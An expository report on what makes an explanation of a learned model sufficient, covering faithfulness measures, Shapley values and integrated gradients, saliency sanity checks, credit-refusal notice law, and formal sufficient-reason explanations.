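# What Counts as a Sufficient Explanation of a Learned Model

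## What an explanation of a learned model is, and what is asked of it

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use learned models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Most large ones are neural networks. The people who build a network can test it on as many inputs as they like, but they usually cannot say how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers in interpretability, also known as explainable AI, try to explain this. They offer many kinds of explanation but have no agreed standard for when one is good enough, partly because they want explanations for different purposes and partly because they use the same few words for different standards.

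### Weights, training and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. To run it, a computer turns the input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights are the same for every input.

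To train a model, developers pick a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the ones they want, and start from random weights. Gradient descent finds the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight w and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. This repeats over many batches of data, and developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. As Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers decide on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but training produces the weights that determine how the network solves the problem.

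Today's chatbots are built on the transformer, which works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each position in the text then has a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding and which every layer adds to. If h is the stream entering a layer, the layer computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and then passes on h′ + MLP(h′), leaving aside a rescaling step. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way for layers to exchange information.

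Attn stands for a set of attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position up to and including it, compares them, and turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. It then copies information from those positions into the current one in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block handles each position separately, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are learned and σ is a nonlinear function. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. Some predictions need very little of this machinery. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", and Elhage and colleagues note that the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which skips every layer, can help store that pairing. A prediction that depends on an earlier word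 needs an attention head to copy information from that word's position.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contributions of individual heads and MLP blocks. But later layers process the whole sum nonlinearly, so the researcher cannot tell from the split alone what any contribution was for.

### Why the weights do not explain the model

Anyone who has a network's weights can reproduce every step of any forward pass. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accept that this is a complete description of the network but deny that it gives anyone an understanding of it. They write that researchers cannot say how a network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to its weights and elementary operations. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules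 will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and the weights of a network that plays it well reflect the game's complexity.

Besides size, Zednik identifies two other difficulties. Weights interact nonlinearly, so knowing each value does not tell anyone what changing it would do, and many networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights. Someone asking why a network gave an output may learn more from one such representation than from a million weights. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which leaves nothing out but is close to useless to a reader.

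Lillicrap and Kording left open whether a trained network could have a readable intermediate description, and at least one small network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a small transformer that had learned modular addition (adding and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face). It used a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only after the model had learned it. The task was simple and the model tiny, so we can infer little from this case about networks that play Go or about chatbots.

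### Four people and one refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to compute a risk score from an applicant's income, date of birth, address and credit history. One applicant's score is 0.794, and the bank refuses the loan. Zednik uses a similar loan model to argue that a system is opaque only to someone who lacks the knowledge their role requires.

The bank employee who acts on the score needs to know that 0.794 means high risk, and would like some evidence that the score does not come from a mistyped date of birth. The applicant wants to know which facts led to the refusal. An examiner checking for discrimination wants to know whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. If it has, the developer repairing it needs to find the variables inside the network that encode the association.

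American law already settles part of what an explanation must tell a credit applicant. A lender who refuses credit must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out the official interpretation, under which the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but lenders must still send accurate reasons.

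Such a notice could satisfy the applicant and be nearly useless to the examiner. Zednik classes both of their questions as "why" questions, but the applicant is asking about one refusal, while the examiner is asking about everyone the model might ever score. The examiner hopes to find that nothing in the model uses birthplace. That is a worst-case claim, and no list of reasons for one refusal can support it.

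### One decision or all of them, outputs or internals

A local explanation covers one output on one input, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. In Sharkey and colleagues' account of the field's history, researchers developed methods for asking why a model made a particular decision after large networks grew in use around 2012, and began asking how a model solves a whole class of problems when later models generalised more widely.

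Explanations also differ in what they explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioural interpretability as the study of a model as a black box, using input-output pairs from a finite set of inputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines the activations and weights to establish how the model computes its output.

The two distinctions are independent. Telling the applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan is local and behavioural. A small decision tree that imitates the loan model on all applicants is global but still behavioural, since its branches need not correspond to anything inside the network. A trace of the activations that led to this one refusal is local and internal. The developer would ideally have a global, internal explanation of how the network combines income and debt for any applicant.

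Behavioural explanations take much less work to produce, and one may be enough for the bank employee. But Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs can compute in radically different ways, one using features that still work in new conditions and the other using a shortcut that happens to work on the test data. If the loan model infers birthplace from the applicant's address, its outputs on a set of test cases might exactly match those of a model that doesn't.

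### Faithfulness, and why it differs from being convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes and why it gives its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe it as accuracy to the model's "true reasoning process", but acknowledge that there is no standard definition of such a process and no way to compare two of them. Shanklin and colleagues add that an explanation can be read in two ways. If a refusal notice singles out income, it may mean that the refusal depends on income, or that income alone was enough to produce it. Either can be true without the other, and formal faithfulness scores based on the two readings can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

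Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible reasons for a model's decisions, but they may not be the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it makes the prediction seem more credible than it should.

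User studies do not avoid this problem, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an imagined system. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanation quality, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also reject comparing explanations with human-written correct answers, because an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

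Researchers disagree about how much plausibility matters once an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem because it rewards persuasion whether or not the model was right. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps plausibility as a goal in its own right, alongside faithfulness and utility (whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do). The positions are closer than they look, because people can't use an explanation they can't follow, and neither side would accept a readable explanation as a substitute for a faithful one.

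### Coverage, brevity and access during training

Coverage is how much of a model, or how many of its behaviours, an explanation accounts for. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that no number of explanations of single decisions can show how a system works as a whole, and that safety in unfamiliar situations requires this knowledge. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the decisive part of the picture does not explain why it outweighs the fruit. The researchers got further by finding neurons inside CLIP that respond to both images and written words. This is good evidence for looking inside a model, but weaker evidence for explaining all of it, since the progress came from a handful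 of neurons.

An explanation should be brief because somebody has to understand it. Lillicrap and Kording hold that, at least so far, any meaningful understanding requires a compact description. Such a description must be readable as well as small. They report that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, cannot readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed versions are unreadable. Shortening an explanation also tends to make it less faithful and less complete. A notice with a few reasons is short because it leaves out most of what the loan model computed, and the developer could not use it to repair anything.

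Most explanation methods explain a finished model. Some researchers also want explanations during training, so they can see when the loan model first begins to rely on birthplace and perhaps prevent it. Models also keep changing after release. Barez and colleagues warn that when a model keeps learning from its users, an evaluation describes an earlier snapshot, and the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while the measured behaviour stays the same. An explanation of one checkpoint must become outdated in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording look for the explanation in the training, because the learning rule, loss function and architecture fit on a few pages, unlike the weights.

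### The several meanings of "completeness" and "fidelity"

Two of the field's common terms need defining before use. One is completeness, a term from work on attribution, which assigns each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses it to mean that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the actual input x and the output for a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image. Attributions can meet this requirement and still mislead. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high card use together raise the risk score by 4 (in log-odds), but only when both are present, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. A standard method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2. The four attributions sum to 9.5,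 and a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. From here on, this report calls the property "attributions that sum to the output" rather than completeness.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out one behaviour. In work on circuits, a complete circuit contains everything the model uses for that behaviour, including back-up components. This report calls that property circuit completeness. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of a behaviour that the identified components account for, and others use "complete understanding" to mean an account of the entire model. This report calls both of these coverage. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use "completeness" to mean faithfulness.

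"Fidelity" is another of those synonyms, but Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a narrower sense. When the explanation is itself a model, such as the decision tree that imitates the loan network, fidelity is the rate at which its decisions match the original's, called output fidelity below. A poor match proves that the tree misdescribes the network somewhere, but a perfect match would prove the tree faithful only if models that make the same predictions always reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind many published tests, but they don't endorse it. The pairs of models that Barez and colleagues describe, which always give the same outputs but work differently inside, are counterexamples.

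## Faithfulness to a single decision

For the refused loan, an attribution might give credit history a score of 0.9, income 0.3 and address 0.1. When the input is a photograph, the features are usually pixels, and researchers display the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map. A rationale is a simpler explanation that lists the important features without scoring them, and people often make one by taking the top few features from an attribution. Anyone who can run the model can test both kinds by changing the input and seeing what happens to the output. (A chatbot's written account of its own reasoning needs other tests.)

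### Three ways to score an explanation

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output in question, such as its probability. Shanklin and colleagues compare three prominent measures of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues introduced the first, infidelity, in 2019:

INFD(φ) = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the tester picks. The product φ·I is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. Using this measure means treating the attributions as predictions of how the score responds to changes in the input.

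DeYoung and colleagues introduced the other two in 2020. They apply to a rationale R, which in that work was a selection of words from a text:

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected features are enough to support the output almost as well as the whole input does. For comprehensiveness, a high score is better, since it means the model needed those features to produce its output. Both scores rely on one particular way of blanking out features, so even a perfect sufficiency score is much weaker than a guarantee that the output would stay the same whatever the other features were.

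Shanklin and colleagues construct a small model on which the three measures disagree completely. It has four features, each on or off. With all four on, the score is 20. Turning off feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and turning off feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two features on, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. The infidelity test turns off one feature at random, and the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions.

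| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the drops in score when each feature is turned off alone, so their infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2, which have the largest attributions, produce a score of only 1 on their own, which makes them the worst rationale on sufficiency. The attributions also fail to predict the effect of turning off pairs. Those of features 3 and 4 add up to 3, but turning both features off lowers the score by 19, so infidelity measured on pairs would not be zero. The model is contrived but not erratic, since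 turning a feature on never lowers the score.

### Whether one criterion is correct

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. A rationale can be read in two ways, one tested by sufficiency and the other by comprehensiveness. An attribution can be read as a set of predictions, a ranking, or a way of selecting the top few features. Once someone specifies which reading is meant, the question of whether the explanation is faithful has a definite answer. To support this, they rewrite eight published measures in a common form, which consists of a choice of changed inputs, a rule for which responses count in the explanation's favour, and a way of combining the results.

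The four-feature model is evidence against the view that one criterion is correct and the others are poor measurements of the same thing, because all three scores are exact. A defender could reply that dependence is the correct criterion, since an explanation should identify what made the difference. But suppose a lender's model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Removing one factor leaves the penalty in place, so a test of dependence counts neither factor as important, although each is sufficient to trigger the penalty. If the penalty applies only when both factors are bad, removing either one cancels it, although neither is sufficient alone. Neither dependence nor sufficiency gives a sensible result in both cases, so I think Shanklin and colleagues are right about this family of tests.

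Their argument is limited because the common form includes only tests that compare the model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who holds that an explanation is faithful only if it correctly describes the model's internal computation would reject all eight measures and would instead test explanations by intervening on the network's components. Shanklin and colleagues mention this position but do not cover such tests.

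Measures of faithfulness often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. The review recommends using several measures and reporting their disagreements. This is sensible for comparing methods in general, but it is less helpful to a lender who has to choose one list of reasons, because averaging the three scores in the table would combine measurements of three different things.

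### Attributions that sum to the output

Some researchers start from rules that every attribution method should satisfy. The best-known rule is that the attributions for an input x must sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output on x and its output on a baseline input x′. Two popular methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, satisfy this rule.

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature measures the effect of a tiny change in that feature. It can be close to zero even for a feature that mattered a great deal, because an S-shaped function flattens out once the feature is large enough. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

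φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. To apply them to a model with K features, let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. Then

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature j. This is the average change in the output when feature j switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all the orders in which the features could switch. SHAP, a widely used version, replaces the single baseline with a distribution of examples, often the training data.

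The function f = 6·x₁·x₂² equals 6 when both features are 1 and 0 at a baseline where both are 0. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can switch from 0 to 1. Whichever feature switches second adds the whole 6, so each gets a value of 3. Integrated gradients gives ∫6α² dα = 2 for x₁ and ∫12α² dα = 4 for x₂. Both pairs sum to 6, so the rule that attributions must sum to the change in output gives no basis for choosing between them. Neither pair shows that setting just one of the features to zero would remove all 6.

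### What these attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can infer about a model's behaviour near an input from its feature attributions. The user might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower a risk score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. They treat each question as a statistical test that chooses between two hypotheses using only the attributions. Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the test rejects the first when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the true hypothesis.

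The theorem covers every method whose attributions sum to the output and which also satisfies linearity. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For all such methods, and for any test based on them,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem that a coin flip does equally well needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second assumption.

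A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Its attribution must equal f(x) − f(x′), however the model behaves between x′ and x. Suppose two such models both output 0 at a baseline income and 5 at the applicant's income. At the applicant's income, one may still be rising while the other has peaked and is falling. Both attributions are 5, so they don't indicate whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, the general proof constructs a model that has both.

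This is a worst-case result, so attribution methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only near the input, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which may be harder than using whole objects.

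The attributions still divide the output difference correctly, but they don't answer the question many users have. To answer it, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than the input. A bank could do this easily with a loan model. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the method soon becomes impractical for images.

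*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features cannot represent even some very simple functions when the features include one correlated group. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Randomising the weights

An older worry was that some saliency maps had little to do with the model. A map that only traces the edges in a photograph can look like a sensible explanation of almost any image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroys what it has learned, and comparing the maps from before and after. A map that depends on what the model learned should change. They randomised all the weights together, then cumulatively layer by layer, then one layer at a time with the others intact. In a second test, they compared maps from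 a normally trained model with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed the randomisation test, because their maps stayed much the same when the model's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation alters the gradients as it passes them back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods and found that all those that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

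*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the case against guided backpropagation by finding that the result of the test depends on the task. In its experiments, each image contained more than one object, but the label depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from those for a random network. This version of the test gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

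Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. That inference is too strong, because a program that used the weights to seed a random pattern would also produce an unrelated map after randomisation. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, although failing it is still a reason for suspicion.

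### Inputs that no applicant could have

Most of the tests above replace some features and keep others, which can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a sentence with most of its words deleted. If the score drops, the deleted words may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to a strange input.

In a credit record, a card's utilisation is its balance divided by its limit, so changing the utilisation alone creates a record that no applicant could have. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) warns that a fitted model is unreliable on such records and suggests treating closely correlated features as one. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) does this by always replacing limit, balance and utilisation together. This keeps the values within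 each group consistent, but the paper does not check whether the combination of groups is plausible.

Other remedies measure something different. A tester can fill in missing features with values that are typical given the remaining ones, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite work showing that SHAP, when computed this way, can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features. ROAR removes features and retrains the model without them. The retrained model has different weights, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about the original.

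### The reasons on a refusal notice

In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lawmakers expected lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, and they wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and to correct errors. Under the official interpretation, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but no particular method is required for finding those factors. For example, a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those at or slightly above the passing score.

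In April 2026 the regulator removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. The change took effect in July, although Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with it. The rule did not change the notice requirements.

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons a lender gives for refusing an applicant, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The lender picks an acceptable reference profile, computes the difference between that profile's score and the applicant's, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the features. It then reports the features that contribute most to the difference as the reasons.

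They demonstrated this on simulated data for 50,000 customers, using a neural network with ten features and a rule that refused anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeded 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference profile. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the gap was 3.241. The applicant's short credit history accounted for 1.928 of this and recent credit inquiries for 1.010, and the ten attributions summed to exactly 3.241. After they merged correlated features into five groups, the same two reasons ranked highest.

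The exact sum does not show that the reference was a good choice. The reference profile used the 75th percentile for each feature, which made it far safer than the bank required. The comparison explains why the applicant was not an excellent customer, but the notice should explain why the applicant did not pass. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the rules and the purposes of the notice favour a reference close to the passing score, and the procedure allows such a reference.

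Even that may not settle which reason comes first. Sudjianto, a co-author of the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. The delinquency contributed most when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. They then compared the applicant with narrowly passing people who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average. Credit use now contributed most, although neither the applicant nor the model had changed. Sudjianto and Burakov add that a lender cannot tell from a large contribution by the credit-card group whether to name high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

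The rules also leave open how to treat joint effects. Splitting them avoids counting them twice, but it kept high card use off the notice for the applicant with a short credit history. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each alone would fix that case, but it fails when either factor alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore criticise the Wells Fargo ranking without proposing a rule to replace it.

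### The European right to an explanation

European law requires more than a list of factors. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises its ruling that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Under the full judgment, published on the legal database BAILII, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

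The explanation in this case may have been unfaithful. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information suggesting that she had very good credit, but it had apparently profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court held that, if so, the firm had to explain the difference. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

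The Court also suggested that an adequate explanation could consist of telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot reliably answer this kind of question. A lender can answer it for particular changes by rerunning the model with the changed data.

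## Input features that guarantee the output

Rerunning a model tests one changed record at a time. A lender may want to make a stronger statement: that a few facts settled the application, and nothing else in it could have changed the result. Researchers in formal explainability, who apply logic and automated proof to learned models, treat this as the strict meaning of a "sufficient" explanation. A set of features S is sufficient for the output of a model f on an input v if

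for every input x: if x agrees with v on all the features in S, then f(x) = f(v).

Unlike the sufficiency score, this definition covers every value the other features could take, so a single exception disqualifies a set.

The set of all features is always sufficient, which makes it useless as an explanation. Researchers therefore look for minimal sufficient sets, which lose the guarantee if any feature is removed. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) calls these sets "prime-implicant explanations", after a notion from Boolean logic. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) calls them "abductive explanations", and *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) made "sufficient reasons" a common name.

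One decision often has several minimal sets. Shih and colleagues describe a university admissions classifier that uses work experience, grades, entrance exam results and whether the person is applying for the first time. It admits a first-time applicant with work experience, good grades and a good exam result. Experience and grades are enough to guarantee that decision. So are experience, exam and first-time status, or exam, grades and first-time status. They also studied a classifier that predicts the party of a member of Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 minimal sets, the smallest containing nine votes.

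### A loan model with three features

Suppose a model approves loans for employed applicants with a good credit record and for unemployed applicants with a guarantor. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) analyse this function in abstract form in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. The model approves an applicant who is employed and has both a good record and a guarantor. The table shows the model's decisions for all applicants who share some of these facts, counting all eight possible applicants equally.

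| Facts shared with the applicant | Share approved | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | No |
| Employed | 1/2 | No |
| Good record | 3/4 | No |
| Guarantor | 3/4 | No |
| Employed, good record | 1 | Yes, minimal |
| Employed, guarantor | 1/2 | No |
| Good record, guarantor | 1 | Yes, minimal |
| All three | 1 | Yes, not minimal |

The same table gives each fact's Shapley value, which is the average change in the share approved when that fact is added, taken over the six possible orders of the three facts. Employment changes nothing when it is added first or last. It adds 1/4 when it comes second, after the good record, and subtracts 1/4 when it comes second, after the guarantor. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, although it belongs to one of the two minimal sets. The good record's value is 3/8 and the guarantor's is 1/8.

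The opposite error is also possible. The model refuses a loan to an applicant who is employed and has a guarantor but has a bad record. The only minimal set is employment and the bad record, so the guarantor could not have made a difference. Yet the guarantor again gets a Shapley value of 1/8.

Both figures are calculated correctly. The 1/8 is an average that includes unemployed applicants, for whom a guarantor matters, but a refused applicant who took it to describe their own case would be misled. Huang and Marques-Silva's *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function whose largest Shapley value belongs to a feature that appears in no minimal set. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did not accept the paper. The dispute is more about whether attributions should track minimal sets than about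 the mathematics. Someone who reads an attribution as an average effect can accept the theorem and keep using Shapley values, but they can't treat a zero as proof that a feature played no part. The theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises in models trained on real data.

The SHAP software adds errors of its own because it only approximates Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its feature rankings with the exact rankings on 3,200 inputs from six small datasets, and the two matched on 113 inputs.

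### How a solver finds a guaranteed set

A network with hundreds of features has too many possible inputs to check one by one, so Ignatiev and colleagues translate the network into constraints and give them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist. Their networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which outputs zero when its input is negative. For each neuron, the researchers add a yes-or-no variable that records whether the output is zero. Once those variables have values, the network is a list of linear equations and inequalities.

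The search starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value, then frees one feature at a time. After each change, the solver looks for an input that agrees with the features still fixed but gets a different output. If it finds one, the search fixes that feature again, and if it proves none exists, the feature stays free. One pass is enough, because adding features to a sufficient set never breaks the guarantee.

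In the loan example, freeing employment first leaves good record and guarantor as the explanation, while freeing the guarantor first leaves employment and good record. Both sets guarantee the output, but the order determines which one the applicant sees.

Finding the smallest sufficient set takes more work. Whenever a guess fails, the solver returns a counterexample, and any sufficient set must include at least one of the features on which the counterexample differs from the applicant. The algorithm collects these requirements and then tries the smallest set that meets them all.

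Ignatiev and colleagues tested both searches on networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons and between 9 and 32 input features. The better of their two solvers usually found a minimal set in under a second, but the sets contained 60.5% of the features on average. Even the smallest sets averaged 52.6% on the datasets where the search finished. A refusal notice with room for a few reasons could rarely list enough features to guarantee the output. On images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, a minimal set took about 53 seconds to find and contained 64% of the pixels on average. The search for a smallest set never finished within an hour.

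Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that checking whether a proposed set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete for networks of this type. One counterexample refutes a set, but complexity theorists strongly believe that no algorithm can always confirm a sufficient set in time polynomial in the size of the network. Deciding whether there is a sufficient set of at most k features is thought to be harder still, because it requires searching over sets as well as checking them. Both problems are easy for a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. The hardness results describe the worst case, so a solver may still do well on a particular network.

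### What weaker guarantees give up

Explanations can be shorter if they allow exceptions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's Anchors method (2018) searches for a set of features that makes the same output highly likely when the other features vary according to a chosen distribution. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on models that no solver could handle. But a 95% guarantee depends on the distribution, and the 5% of exceptions might all be people from one group.

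Fixing another feature can also weaken a probabilistic guarantee. In the table, 3/4 of the applicants with a guarantor are approved, but only 1/2 of those who have a guarantor and are employed. Freeing features one at a time may therefore no longer lead to a minimal set. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives fast algorithms for decision trees and some other simple models, but these algorithms are only sure to find a locally minimal set.

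Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) show in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that allowing exceptions moves an exact search into a class of problems believed to be harder. Checking a set of features then requires counting the inputs that give the same output, instead of looking for one that gives a different output. The problem becomes easier if the algorithm may give either answer when the probability of the same output falls just short of the target, because sampling can then estimate the count.

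Another option is to ignore impossible inputs. The strict definition includes applicants who could never exist, such as someone whose card balance, limit and utilisation are inconsistent. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) excludes such combinations, which can shorten the explanations. For example, if we assume that everyone with a good record is employed, a good record alone is sufficient in the loan model, but the guarantee fails if an unemployed applicant with a good record appears.

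For images, researchers often consider only inputs close to the original, in which each pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. Specialised programs called network verifiers can handle much larger networks than the early solvers could. The VeriX system (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) uses one to explain image classifiers in this way. The guarantee doesn't apply to a different photograph of the same object.

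### Circuits with proofs

The same approach works on a network's components. A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it reproduces the network's output while the other components are held at neutral or unrelated values. Researchers usually test sufficiency on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to prove it for a continuous range of inputs.

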